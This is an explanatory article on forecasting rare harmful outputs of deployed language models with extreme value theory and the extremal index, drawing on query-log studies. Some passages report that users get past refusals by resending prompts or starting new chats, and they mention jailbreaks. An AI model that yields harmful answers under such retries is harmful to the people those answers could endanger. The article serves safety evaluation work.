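# Dependent queries and clustered failures: using the extremal index to forecast rare failures of deployed AI models

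## What does a forecast of rare failures assume about the queries?

Before releasing a language model, developers test it on a set of inputs and check whether any output shows an unwanted behavior, such as instructions for making a poison gas. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions of queries a day. Some researchers therefore try to forecast failures that the test was too small to contain. They use methods from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate floods higher than any on record.

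The usual forecast assumes that a deployment's queries are drawn independently. Real queries are often related, as when a person rewords a question that the model has just refused, so failures may come in clusters. Extreme value theory measures this clustering with the extremal index, a number from 0 to 1. Only some parts of the forecast assume independence, and how much clustering matters depends on which ones.

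Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a chat model whose refusals tend to fail on only one in every hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would most likely include none of these, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred. Deployment on that scale is realistic. OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each user sent one query, a failure that affects one query in a million would occur about a thousand times.

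### The basic terms

A *query* is one input to a model. It can come from a person, a program or an agent, which is a model that carries out a task through a chain of calls and tool actions. For example, "How is chlorine gas made?" typed into a chat window is a query.

Language models usually pick their words at random, with some words more probable than others, so the same query can get a refusal one time and instructions the next. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that a sampled response to it shows the unwanted behavior. If 3 of 1,000 sampled responses to the chlorine question contain working instructions, its estimated elicitation probability is 0.003.

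Small but nonzero elicitation probabilities seem to be common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The exact percentages are uncertain because an automated judge decided which answers were harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged harmless answers at random at a rate of one in 10,000, those errors alone would flag about 63% of requests at least once over 10,000 samples.

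The *marginal failure rate*, p, is the probability that a random query from the deployment fails, without taking into account whether other queries fail. It is the average elicitation probability over all the queries the deployment might receive. If one query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.01 and the rest have zero, p is one in 100,000.

A *threshold* is a high value the analyst sets, and an *exceedance* is an observation above it. If the threshold for the elicitation probability is 0.5, a query with a probability of 0.6 is an exceedance. If the record has only yes-or-no outcomes, an exceedance is a failure.

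Two further terms describe a whole deployment of n queries, and both come from Jones and colleagues. The *worst-query risk* is the largest elicitation probability among the n queries. For three queries with elicitation probabilities of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.3, it is 0.3. The *aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one output shows the behavior when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p_elicit(x₁)) × (1 − p_elicit(x₂)) × … × (1 − p_elicit(xₙ))

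For the same three queries, the aggregate risk is about 0.31, hardly more than the risk from the worst query alone. With many queries, the difference can be much larger. Ten thousand queries with an elicitation probability of 0.0001 each have a worst-query risk of 0.0001 and an aggregate risk of about 0.63. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to elicit the behavior.

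### Extending the tail beyond the data

Extreme value theory extends the tail of a distribution past the largest observation. For example, an engineer with fifty years of river levels may need to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in two hundred years. This is possible because the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three families of distribution, if it converges at all. One of these is the Gumbel family. An analyst who knows the family can fit its tail to the highest observations and estimate levels that haven't yet been observed. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the work by Jones and colleagues, compares the procedure to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to estimate how cold the deep water is.

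Jones and colleagues named their version the Gumbel-tail method. It goes as follows, with natural logarithms throughout.

1. Turn the elicitation probability of every evaluation query into a score, ψ = −log(−log p_elicit). The score rises with the probability but spreads the values out over the whole number line. A probability of 0.000001 becomes −2.63, 0.01 becomes −1.53, and 0.9 becomes 2.25.
2. Estimate the survival function S(ψ), the share of queries whose score is higher than ψ. In an evaluation of m queries, the usual estimate at the i-th highest score is i/(m + 1), so the top score among 1,000 gets 1/1,001.
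3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, by least squares. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores.
4. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that one query in n exceeds. Call it Q_ψ(n). Setting S to 1/n gives −log n = a·Q_ψ(n) + b, and therefore

   Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

5. Turn the score back into a probability with Q_p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n))).

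The original paper's final formula, −(log n − b)/a, has the opposite sign on b from the derived form and does not follow from the line before it. The paper's appendix confirms the derived form. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the slope is a = −1/β and the intercept is b = μ/β, so the derived formula gives μ + β log n, the correct tail level. Schwarzer and Niekum also use the derived form in their review of the method.

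The sign makes a large difference. With invented values of a = −5 and b = −16.5, the line gives the one-in-a-thousand query an elicitation probability of about 0.0011 and the one-in-a-million query about 0.18. In a larger deployment, a model that looks safe in a thousand-query test would then face a query that elicits the failure nearly one time in five. With the sign as printed, the one-in-a-million query would have an elicitation probability above 0.99.

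Jones and colleagues argue partly by analogy that the tail should be straight. A language model's error falls regularly as training continues, and taking the highest score from more and more queries resembles a longer search, so the highest score might grow in a similarly regular way. This analogy motivates the assumption but doesn't prove it, and Schwarzer and Niekum point out several tail shapes for which the line is wrong, including the bell curve's. The bell curve's maxima do approach the Gumbel family, but the logarithm of its survival function keeps bending downward, so a line fitted to a small sample and extended far will overshoot.

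### Where independence enters

So far n has served only to pick out a level in the distribution of a single query. A forecast about a deployment also has to say how n queries behave together. Write X₁, …, Xₙ for their scores, u for a threshold, and F(u) for the probability that one score is at or below u. The standard calculation is

P(all n scores ≤ u) = P(X₁ ≤ u) × P(X₂ ≤ u) × … × P(Xₙ ≤ u) = F(u)ⁿ

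Angell and colleagues subtract this product from 1 to get the chance that the worst of n unseen queries lies above a threshold u. If one query in a million exceeds u and the deployment has a million queries, F(u)ⁿ is about 0.37, so the chance of at least one exceedance is about 63%.

The calculation makes two assumptions about the queries. Splitting the joint probability into a product requires *independence*, which means that knowing some queries scored low does not change the odds for the others. Replacing the n factors with one factor raised to the power n requires all queries to come from the *same distribution*.

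Either assumption can fail without the other. If office workers send the weekday queries and students send the weekend ones, with no connection between any two queries, the factors differ but their product is still the right answer. If instead someone picks one query at random and sends it a hundred times, each of the hundred, taken alone, has the same distribution as any other query, but they all have the same score. The probability that all hundred scores stay below u is then F(u), not F(u)¹⁰⁰. With F(u) = 0.99, that is 99% rather than 37%.

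Sending a query again still gives the model another chance to fail. If a query has an elicitation probability of 0.01, a hundred copies of it have a worst-query risk of 0.01, the same as a single copy, but an aggregate risk of 0.63. A forecast therefore needs to treat dependence between scores separately from dependence between actual failures.

Independence enters the Gumbel-tail method less visibly. The level Q_ψ(n) is a property of one random query, so dependence between queries doesn't change it. Jones and colleagues, however, use it to forecast the worst-query risk, which is a maximum over all n queries. Under the product formula, the probability that all n scores stay at or below that level is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 0.37 for any large n. The true worst query therefore exceeds the forecast about 63% of the time, even when the fitted line is perfect. If the queries are dependent, that percentage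 may be different.

Their forecast of aggregate risk relies on independence more explicitly. For each query in a simulated deployment, they draw a separate random number between 0 and 1 and look up the elicitation probability at that position in the distribution. They use the evaluation data for the body of the distribution and the fitted line for the tail. The draws are independent, so a simulated deployment never includes a user who tries ten versions of one request.

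Dependence between queries also affects the line fitted to the evaluation scores. Ten top scores from ten unrelated queries carry more information about the tail than ten from rewordings of one question, but the least-squares fit does not distinguish the two cases.

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. They note that adversaries may adjust their queries to the model's responses and that users may take a model into new settings, but they leave both for later work. The omission could matter because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports, a shift in the distribution can make catastrophic failures significantly more common, whether the shift is accidental or an attacker causes it with a jailbreak. Schwarzer and Niekum assume that evaluation and deployment tasks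 are independent draws from the same distribution. They warn that even if this holds, a dangerous kind of query may be common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the evaluation, so that the fitted line describes only the remaining, harmless queries.

### What dependence can change

Dependence between queries does not change the expected number of failures. Expected values add whether or not the queries are related, so n queries with a marginal failure rate of p produce np failures on average. For example, a million queries with a failure rate of one in a million give one expected failure.

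The chance of at least one failure is easy to confuse with the expected number of failures. Angell and colleagues use these same numbers to illustrate the danger of scale, and in a footnote they approximate the chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, by np, which gives 1. The approximation works only while np is small. At np = 1, the expected number of failures is one, but the chance of at least one is about 63% if the queries fail independently.

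Any statement about how the number of failures varies around its average also depends on whether the queries are independent. With a million independent queries and a failure rate of one in a million, a deployment has about a 37% chance of no failures, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. If failures cluster, the same average of one can come from many deployments with none and a few with dozens. A developer who can handle single incidents but not fifty in an afternoon needs to know whether to expect such clusters.

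The evaluation's result also depends on whether its queries are independent. If 1,000 independent queries produce no failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the marginal failure rate is below about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass such a test only one time in twenty. This is already a weak guarantee for a deployment of a million queries, where a rate just under 0.3% would mean nearly 3,000 failures. The guarantee is even weaker if the 1,000 queries are twenty rewordings each of fifty questions. When rewordings tend to pass or fail together, the model has had fewer than 1,000 separate chances to fail, so the 0.3% bound is too low.

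## In what ways do real queries depend on one another?

Logs of real use contain many groups of queries like the twenty rewordings of each question in the invented test. Queries can depend on one another because they share wording, a sender, a goal, a conversation, or the state of the model that answers them. *Model state* here means the model's version and settings, plus anything the service has stored, such as a saved answer. The table sorts the common cases by what the queries share.

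| Case | What the queries share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Identical retry | Text, user and goal | The random choices in sampling, and the context if the user stays in the same chat |
| Small rewording | User, goal and most of the text | A few words |
| Template sent by a program | Sender and most of the text | The data that the program fills in |
| Prompt copied between users | Text and often the goal | The user and the date |
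| Turns of one conversation | User and context | The newest message |
| One person's habits | User and style of phrasing | The task |

In every case the queries also share the same model state until the provider changes the model. Until then, an identical retry in a fresh chat has the same elicitation probability as the original query, while a reworded query may have a different one.

### Retries and rewordings

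Some of the most detailed counts of retries come from studies of programmers. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) studied Transform Code, a tool inside Google's code editor. A developer selects a few lines, types an instruction such as "simplify this", and accepts or rejects the edit that a language model proposes. The logs cover January 27 to February 23, 2025, and include developers who used the tool at least 24 times in that period.

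Nam and colleagues found that roughly 7% of about 100,000 requests repeated the previous prompt, counting a repeat if the same prompt came again within ten minutes for code at most three lines away. They also found that about 22,000 of roughly 108,000 pairs of prompts (20%) were identical. This second sample includes only pairs of requests made within ten minutes of each other for similar code, so it leaves out requests that nobody followed up. The 7% is therefore the better estimate of how much traffic consists of identical retries. If the two samples are otherwise comparable, about a third of all requests came soon after another request for the same piece of code.

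A few developers sent the same prompt up to 13 times. Developers who reworded a prompt usually changed little. But prompts sent close together in time and from nearby code don't always share a goal. The researchers read roughly 130 pairs of prompts from the same region of code and found that around half concerned different tasks.

For general chat, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort user messages from WildChat-1M, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In conversations with more than one turn, they found:

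- 27.07% initial requests
- 40.40% new requests
- 26.51% re-attempts with feedback, where the user refines or corrects the request
- 4.77% re-attempts without feedback, where the user repeats the prompt
- 1.25% positive feedback

About 36% of follow-ups were re-attempts with feedback and 7% were plain repeats. After the fifth turn, re-attempts with feedback made up 83.15% of user messages. Some messages counted as "new requests" substantially reformulate the original request, so the share of follow-ups that pursue the same goal is probably higher than these figures.

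This method misses anyone who retries in a new chat. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, looked for such retries among 275,635 English story requests from a larger edition of WildChat with 4.8 million conversations. They split the opening of each prompt into overlapping three-token sequences and linked two prompts if they shared at least half of their combined sequences. Within each linked group, they attached every prompt to the most similar earlier one, which gave 24,291 "edit trees". In 94.2% of cases, the earlier prompt came from a different conversation. That figure excludes short follow-ups in the same chat, such as "make it about a cat", because the study covered only edits to whole prompts.

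The median tree has 3 prompts, the mean is 8.47, and the largest has 1,811. Together the trees hold about 206,000 prompts, or three-quarters of all the story requests. The median is a poor measure of how much a random query depends on others, because large trees contain more of the prompts. The reported mean and standard deviation (27.5) imply that the average prompt in a tree belongs to a tree of about 98 prompts.

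The number of near-duplicates in a log also depends on the matching rule. For 13,197 WildChat prompts, *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports rates of 5.81% for exact duplicates and 31.32% for near-duplicates. The paper doesn't make clear what these are percentages of, but the looser rule caught more than five times as many duplicates.

Rates also differ between products. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that 40% to 50% of the prompts in an image-generation dataset were duplicates throughout the period studied. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports a reformulation rate of 44.4% for chat users in production data from a creative assistant. Most of these users had seen the output and wanted to change it, for example to "make it bluer".

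### Templates and automated traffic

Programs send more repetitive queries than people do. When Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for varied prompts to study unexpected model behavior in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, they found large families of near-identical automated prompts in WildChat, including some from image-generation and data-labeling bots. Prompts in a family start the same way, so the team grouped prompts by their first 100 characters, ignoring differences in whitespace, and kept at most five from each group.

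That rule suits a search for varied behaviors, but it would distort a forecast. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 logged prompts come from one template. After thinning, the template's share falls from 10% to about 0.06%. If only that template triggers the failure, the estimated marginal failure rate falls by a factor of about 180, even though the bot will still send a tenth of the traffic.

Providers seldom release the text of prompts, but they do publish data on their caches. When two prompts begin with the same tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads), the provider can store the computation for the shared opening and reuse it. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two records of cache use at Alibaba Cloud, from December 2024 and February 2025. One came from chatbots and other consumer services, and the other from business programs.

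Fewer than 0.1% of the business requests continued an earlier conversation, but an unlimited cache could have supplied 54% of the stored blocks that these requests needed. Single-turn requests accounted for 97% of the reuse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to programs that attach the same fixed instructions to every request. About 80% of the reuse happened within 10 seconds, compared with 10 minutes for the consumer services. Some business blocks, however, stayed in use for up to 20 hours.

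A shared opening sometimes makes up most of the prompt. *DualMap* (2026) describes a tool-and-agent workload in which 76% of requests shared at least half of their text with the start of an earlier request, compared with 48% in a conversation workload. A shared opening is weaker evidence of shared risk than a repeated prompt, because a translation program may attach the same instructions to a recipe and to a chemistry paper.

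A few clients also dominate the traffic. In one production workload from *ServeGen* (2025), 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. The top clients' requests were stable in most respects apart from their rate, so if one client's template triggers a flaw, the failure could recur for as long as that client keeps sending requests.

The newest large record, *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026), contains 6.12 billion requests to a platform that hosts models for developers, from April 2025 to April 2026. When a user sent another request to the same model, it arrived within 0.1 seconds of the previous one about half the time, and within 10 seconds about 80% of the time. People can't type a new request in 0.1 seconds, so programs must have sent a large share of these. The gaps became shorter toward early 2026, and Nixon and colleagues suggest that the spread of agents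 may be one reason.

Even separate accounts may not be independent. In this record, many accounts using one popular model became active at about the same time. Nixon and colleagues think related accounts or coordinated applications might explain this. For example, one customer might split traffic across several accounts to stay under the platform's limits. If so, an analyst who treated each account as a separate source would overestimate the number of independent senders.

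### Prompts copied between users

Copied prompts can make queries dependent even when they are sent months apart by people who have never met. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025) examined 92 software projects and found that 15 contained prompts identical to those in another project, with 661 copies of 260 distinct prompts. Each copy can keep producing queries until someone edits the code. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found high rates of duplicate prompts within the same month, and substantial rates across different months, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models.

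People can also ask the same thing without copying. In a log of web searches, *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) found at least one paraphrase for 70% of the queries. Searches are short and many people look for the same few things, so the share for chatbots could well be lower.

Wang and colleagues, however, found that different users' requests rarely shared cached text. They suggest this is because users write their own instructions rather than take them from prompt libraries. This finding is consistent with the search log, because a cache counts only prompts that begin with the same tokens and so misses people who ask the same question in different words.

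In the WildChat story prompts, copying is hard to tell from one person's retries. Near-identical prompts often came from different internet addresses. Users may have shared the prompts on a forum, but Deshmukh and colleagues think one person on several networks is the simpler explanation. They therefore merged the addresses, which left 2,583 inferred users with at least one tree. One of these users accounts for 5,560 of the 24,291 trees. If some of the prompts did circulate on a forum, the merging counted several people as one user.

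### Conversations, habits and saved answers

A chatbot receives the earlier conversation with every new message, so each answer becomes part of the next input. In the consumer record from Alibaba Cloud, 54% of requests were single-turn and the longest conversation had 232 turns. Users sent another message after about half of the single-turn requests and about 80% of the later ones, so conversations that had already continued were more likely to go on. In *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of chats with search-equipped models, 22.4% of conversations had more than one turn. *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (2026) reports that 34.3% and 26.1% of requests, rather than conversations, belonged to multi-turn sessions in records from two organizations.

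Deshmukh and colleagues offer a rare comparison that separates the effect of context from the effect of the text. Some users sent a refused prompt again both in the same conversation and in a new one. The repeated prompt avoided another refusal 7% of the time in the same conversation and 28% of the time in a new one. The user, goal and text were the same, but the new conversation didn't contain the earlier refusal. The comparison includes only people who tried both, and an answer that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily harmful.

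Over longer periods, people also repeat their own style. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) follows 7,955 WildChat users through 139,535 sessions between April 2023 and May 2024. It splits the first prompt of each session into the task ("a template email for school") and the phrasing around it ("I need"), then turns both parts into vectors to measure how far each new prompt is from the user's earlier ones.

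Regular users kept bringing new kinds of task, about 0.65 per session, but settled on two to four kinds of phrasing within about five sessions. Users who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it 11.5 times as often afterwards as users who hadn't. Across 13 such keywords the ratio ranged from 5.7 to 49.4, compared with 2.2 for the letter "b", which Zhu and colleagues used as a baseline.

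Zhu and colleagues interpret this as path dependence, meaning that early choices shape later ones, but habitually polite people would produce much the same pattern. Although the statistical model allows for differences between users, it can't fully separate the two explanations, because having written "please" early on is a fixed fact about a user. The cause hardly matters for a forecast, because either way a thousand queries from ten people will probably contain fewer ways of asking than a thousand from a thousand people. Users did not converge on a common phrasing as they gained experience.

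Model state can make queries depend on one another even more strongly than their text does. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) studies a chatbot site that sometimes replays a stored answer word for word when a prompt is repeated. If the stored answer is harmful, every replay repeats the failure without sampling the model again. A change of model can have the opposite effect. When GPT-4 became available alongside GPT-3.5, users who switched began to vary their phrasing again.

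### Which prompts people repeat

People are more likely to try again after they reject an answer or are refused one. After rejecting an edit, Google's developers next sent another request for the same part of the code 24.3% of the time, compared with 11.9% after accepting one, though some of the requests after an acceptance may have been for a new task. Among sensitive story prompts in WildChat, 17% of those that followed a refusal were resends of the same text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed any other answer.

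When safety training works, the model refuses and the user is disappointed, so retries concentrate on requests that the model is supposed to refuse. These are also the requests most likely to produce a harmful answer if the refusal fails. Suppose 2% of distinct prompts have an elicitation probability of 0.01 and the rest have zero. If people send every prompt once, the marginal failure rate is 0.0002. If they send the risky prompts five times on average and the others once, it rises to about 0.0009. An evaluation set with the duplicates removed would still give 0.0002, underestimating the expected number of failures by a factor of more than four.

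Refusals don't explain all of the repetition. The models refused about 23% of sexually explicit and similar story prompts, compared with 1.9% of the others, and the same users built trees 1.78 times as large around explicit prompts as around others. But when Deshmukh and colleagues looked only at trees without any refusal, the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as large. Failures can cluster when a user keeps asking for variations after getting a forbidden answer, since this may add dozens of failures to the log. A user who stops at the first forbidden answer adds only one, however many attempts came before it.

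### What the logs leave out

The studies by Jin, Deshmukh, Karvonen, Zhu and their colleagues all rely on WildChat, so their results are not independent evidence about chatbot users in general. WildChat gave people free access to models in return for permission to publish their conversations. Deshmukh and colleagues suspect that this attracted technically skilled users and people who wanted to send disallowed prompts anonymously, but they can't measure how much this skews the data. The models were also older, from GPT-3.5 to o1-mini, and people may retry less or differently when a newer model gives better answers.

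The providers' records are newer and much larger but leave out most of the content. Nixon and colleagues had no prompt text, and Wang and colleagues had only scrambled codes for short stretches of it. Such records can show that two requests came from the same account a tenth of a second apart, but not whether both were for the same thing. Providers also don't seem to publish how often people press a "regenerate" button, which would be the most direct measure of identical retries in chat.

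All these studies count repeated queries rather than repeated dangerous failures, and most of the logs are too small to contain many such failures. At a marginal failure rate of one in a million, the 100,000 requests from Google's developers would contain 0.1 failures on average. The larger edition of WildChat, at about 2.5 turns per conversation, would contain about a dozen.

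## What is the extremal index?

If n scores are independent, the probability that they all stay at or below a threshold u is F(u)ⁿ, where F(u) is the probability for a single score. The repetition in these logs makes the scores dependent. For many kinds of dependence, only the exponent changes, and the probability becomes about F(u)^(nθ) for a high threshold, where θ is the extremal index. If θ = 0.2, the scores of a million related queries are about as likely to all stay below a high threshold as those of 200,000 independent ones.

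The idea of the extremal index predates the term. In 1954 Watson studied the maxima of sequences in which observations more than a fixed number of steps apart are independent. His paper prompted Loynes's *Extreme Values in Uniformly Mixing Stationary Stochastic Processes* (1965), which covered a wider class of sequences, in which dependence may fade gradually. Leadbetter's *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences* (1983) introduced the term "extremal index" and developed the general theory.

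### The definition

The theory applies to a *stationary* sequence X₁, X₂, …, one whose joint distribution does not change when the whole sequence shifts in time. The scores of successive queries are roughly stationary while the mix of users and tasks stays steady and the provider does not change the model. As before, F is the distribution of a single observation, and Mₙ is the largest of the first n observations.

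With a fixed threshold, the expected number of exceedances grows with n, and sooner or later one is almost certain. Leadbetter therefore raises the threshold as n grows, choosing levels uₙ at which the expected number of exceedances settles at a fixed value τ:

n(1 − F(uₙ)) → τ

For τ = 1, uₙ is the level that one query in n exceeds, which the Gumbel-tail method calls Q_ψ(n). If the observations are independent, the chance that none of them exceeds uₙ is about (1 − τ/n)ⁿ, which tends to e^(−τ). A stationary sequence has extremal index θ if, for every τ > 0,

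P(Mₙ ≤ uₙ) → e^(−θτ)

Independent observations have θ = 1. Since F(uₙ)ⁿ is close to e^(−τ), the limit e^(−θτ) is close to F(uₙ)^(nθ). With τ = 1 and θ = 0.2, the chance of no exceedance is about 82%, compared with 37% under independence, although the expected number of exceedances is one in both cases.

The definition requires thresholds that can keep rising, which a log of yes-or-no outcomes doesn't have. The closest equivalent is to let the marginal failure rate p shrink as n grows, so that np tends to τ. The probability of no failures is then about (1 − p)^(nθ). Because a real model has a fixed p, this formula is an approximation, and it is accurate only when p is small and the deployment is much longer than any cluster.

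### Sequences with a known index

In the simplest example, each independent draw appears m times in a row. The n observations contain about n/m distinct draws, and all n stay below the threshold u when the distinct draws do. The probability of this is about F(u)^(n/m), so θ = 1/m. If every user sends each prompt exactly five times and the score is the prompt's elicitation probability, θ is 0.2.

In the next example, neighboring observations overlap without being equal. Let Z₀, Z₁, Z₂, … be independent draws with distribution G, and let

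Xᵢ = max(Zᵢ, Zᵢ₋₁)

One could think of a conversation whose risk at each turn depends on the riskier of the last two messages. Xᵢ stays at or below u only if both draws do, so F(u) = G(u)². The largest of X₁, …, Xₙ is the largest of the n + 1 draws Z₀, …, Zₙ, and therefore

P(Mₙ ≤ u) = G(u)ⁿ⁺¹ = F(u)^((n+1)/2)

For large n the exponent is about n/2, so θ = 1/2. Every very high draw produces two exceedances. In *Some Variations on the Extremal Index*, Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021) take the maximum over three neighboring draws instead and get θ = 1/3.

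The exceedances in a cluster need not be adjacent. Abadi, Freitas and Freitas (2018) use the sequence max(Zᵢ, Zᵢ₋₂) in *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index and the mean of the limiting cluster size distribution*. A high draw produces two exceedances two steps apart, usually with an ordinary value between them, and the index is again 1/2. Similarly, in a busy log, other users' queries can fall between one user's two attempts.

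The *max-autoregressive process* has an effect that fades instead of stopping after a fixed number of steps. Leadbetter presents a version due to de Haan, in which each observation is either a new draw or a fraction α of the previous observation, whichever is larger:

Xᵢ = max(αXᵢ₋₁, Zᵢ), with 0 < α < 1 and P(Zᵢ ≤ x) = exp(−1/x)

The index follows in three steps.

1. Tracing the sequence back, Xᵢ is the largest of Zᵢ, αZᵢ₋₁, α²Zᵢ₋₂ and so on. The probability that αᵏZ stays at or below x is exp(−αᵏ/x). Multiplying these probabilities gives F(x) = exp(−(1 + α + α² + …)/x) = exp(−1/((1 − α)x)).
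2. The carried-over value αXᵢ₋₁ is always smaller than Xᵢ₋₁, so it can't be the first to exceed x. All n observations therefore stay at or below x exactly when X₁ and the new draws Z₂, …, Zₙ do. This has probability F(x) × exp(−(n − 1)/x).
3. By step 1, exp(−1/x) equals F(x)^(1−α). The probability is thus F(x) raised to the power 1 + (n − 1)(1 − α). Divided by n, this exponent tends to 1 − α.

So θ = 1 − α. If each observation passes on 80% of its value, the index is 0.2.

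When each observation is the sum of the carried-over part and the new draw, rather than the larger of the two, the index also depends on how heavy the tail is. Buriticá and colleagues consider Xᵢ = φXᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ, where Zᵢ follows Student's t distribution, whose heavy tails get lighter as its degrees of freedom ν increase. The absolute values |Xᵢ| have index 1 − |φ|^ν. With φ = 0.8, the index is 0.2 for ν = 1 and about 0.59 for ν = 4. With Gaussian draws, it is 1 however close φ is to 1.

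### Conditions on distant and nearby queries

Leadbetter's theory separates dependence over long distances from dependence between neighbors, with one condition for each.

The condition D(uₙ) concerns long distances. Take two groups of positions between 1 and n, with the second group starting at least l steps after the first one ends. Let A be the event that every observation in the first group stays at or below uₙ, and B the same event for the second group. D(uₙ) requires the difference

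|P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)|

to stay below a bound that tends to zero as n grows, for some gap l that becomes negligible compared with n. The bound must hold for every such choice of groups.

D(uₙ) is weaker than general independence between distant stretches, because it covers only whether all the scores in a stretch stay below the threshold. A user may write "please" in January and again in June without violating D(uₙ), as long as a January with no high scores barely changes the chance of a high score in June. An undetected flaw that raises the risk of every query for months would violate it.

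The condition D′(uₙ) rules out local bunching. It requires the quantity

n × [P(X₁ > uₙ, X₂ > uₙ) + P(X₁ > uₙ, X₃ > uₙ) + … + P(X₁ > uₙ, X_(n/k) > uₙ)]

to become negligible for large n once k is large. This is roughly the expected number of pairs of exceedances less than n/k steps apart. For independent observations, each probability in the bracket is about (τ/n)² and there are about n/k of them, so the total is about τ²/k and vanishes as k grows. For max(Zᵢ, Zᵢ₋₁), one very high draw is enough to make X₁ and X₂ exceed the threshold together. That term alone contributes about τ/2 whatever the value of k, so D′(uₙ) fails.

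If both conditions hold, θ = 1 even if the observations are dependent, and the maximum behaves as if they were independent. According to Davis (1982), Leadbetter proved this in 1974, and Watson, Loynes and O'Brien had earlier reached similar results under stronger assumptions. In his 1983 paper, Leadbetter studied what remains true without D′(uₙ).

### Why a single number is enough

Under D(uₙ) alone, any limit of P(Mₙ ≤ uₙ) must have the form e^(−θτ). Leadbetter credits this result to Chernick, who extended one by Loynes, and proves a more general version by cutting the sequence into blocks, as outlined below.

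1. Cut the n positions into k blocks of equal length and ignore the last l positions of each. With a million queries, 100 blocks and l = 100, this leaves out 10,000 queries. For τ = 1 they contain 0.01 exceedances on average, too few to matter.
2. The shortened blocks are now at least l steps apart, so D(uₙ) allows their probabilities to be multiplied. The chance that the whole sequence stays at or below uₙ is approximately the chance that one block does, raised to the power k.
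3. Let ψ(τ) be the limiting chance of no exceedance when the expected number is τ. A single block expects τ/k exceedances, so its chance of having none is ψ(τ/k). Step 2 then gives ψ(τ) = ψ(τ/k)ᵏ for every whole number k.
4. The only positive functions that satisfy this equation and never increase with τ are the exponentials e^(−θτ).
5. The chance of at least one exceedance in a block can't be larger than the expected number, τ/k. So ψ(τ) is at least (1 − τ/k)ᵏ, which tends to e^(−τ), and θ can't be above 1. It can't be negative either, because ψ is a probability.

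By Step 5, dependence in a stationary sequence that satisfies D(uₙ) can lower the limiting chance of at least one exceedance, but never raise it above the value for independent queries with the same F.

The argument shows what form a limit must have, but it doesn't guarantee that a limit exists. Leadbetter cites an example by O'Brien in which each even-numbered observation is a function of the one before it and no extremal index exists. D(uₙ) holds in that example, so P(Mₙ ≤ uₙ) keeps moving between two bounds as n grows. If a sequence satisfies D(uₙ), though, convergence at one value of τ is enough to establish the index for every τ.

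A sequence can have an extremal index without satisfying D(uₙ). In Leadbetter's version of the repeated draws, every draw appears twice in a row, and a coin toss decides whether the first observation starts a pair or completes one. Distant stretches of the sequence depend on the same toss, so the sequence violates D(uₙ), but θ is still 1/2.

The extremal index can also be zero. In another example by de Haan, each draw Z is heavy-tailed and its effect falls by one unit per step, so Xᵢ is the largest of Zᵢ, Zᵢ₋₁ − 1, Zᵢ₋₂ − 2 and so on. As the threshold rises, a typical peak exceeds it by more and takes longer to fall back below it, so the clusters lengthen without limit. If the chance that Z exceeds x falls like 1/x², the largest of n observations grows in proportion to √n, whereas it would grow in proportion to n if the observations were independent with the same F.

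### Cluster sizes and last exceedances

The same blocks connect θ to the size of clusters. Leadbetter treats all exceedances in one block as a cluster, with blocks much longer than a typical cluster and much shorter than the sequence. If N is the number of exceedances in a block, the mean cluster size is the average of N over the blocks that have any:

E[N | N ≥ 1] = E[N] / P(N ≥ 1)

The numerator is τ/k, and the denominator is 1 − e^(−θτ/k), which is close to θτ/k when there are many blocks. The ratio tends to 1/θ, so an index of 0.2 means that clusters contain five exceedances on average.

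O'Brien (1987), in *Extreme Values for Stationary and Markov Sequences*, derives the index without defining a cluster. He shows that P(Mₙ ≤ u) is close to F(u) raised to the power n × q, where q is the probability that the next p − 1 observations after an exceedance all stay at or below u. As n grows, p must grow at a suitable rate, so that it is long enough to reach the end of a cluster but much shorter than the whole sequence. Under these conditions q tends to θ.

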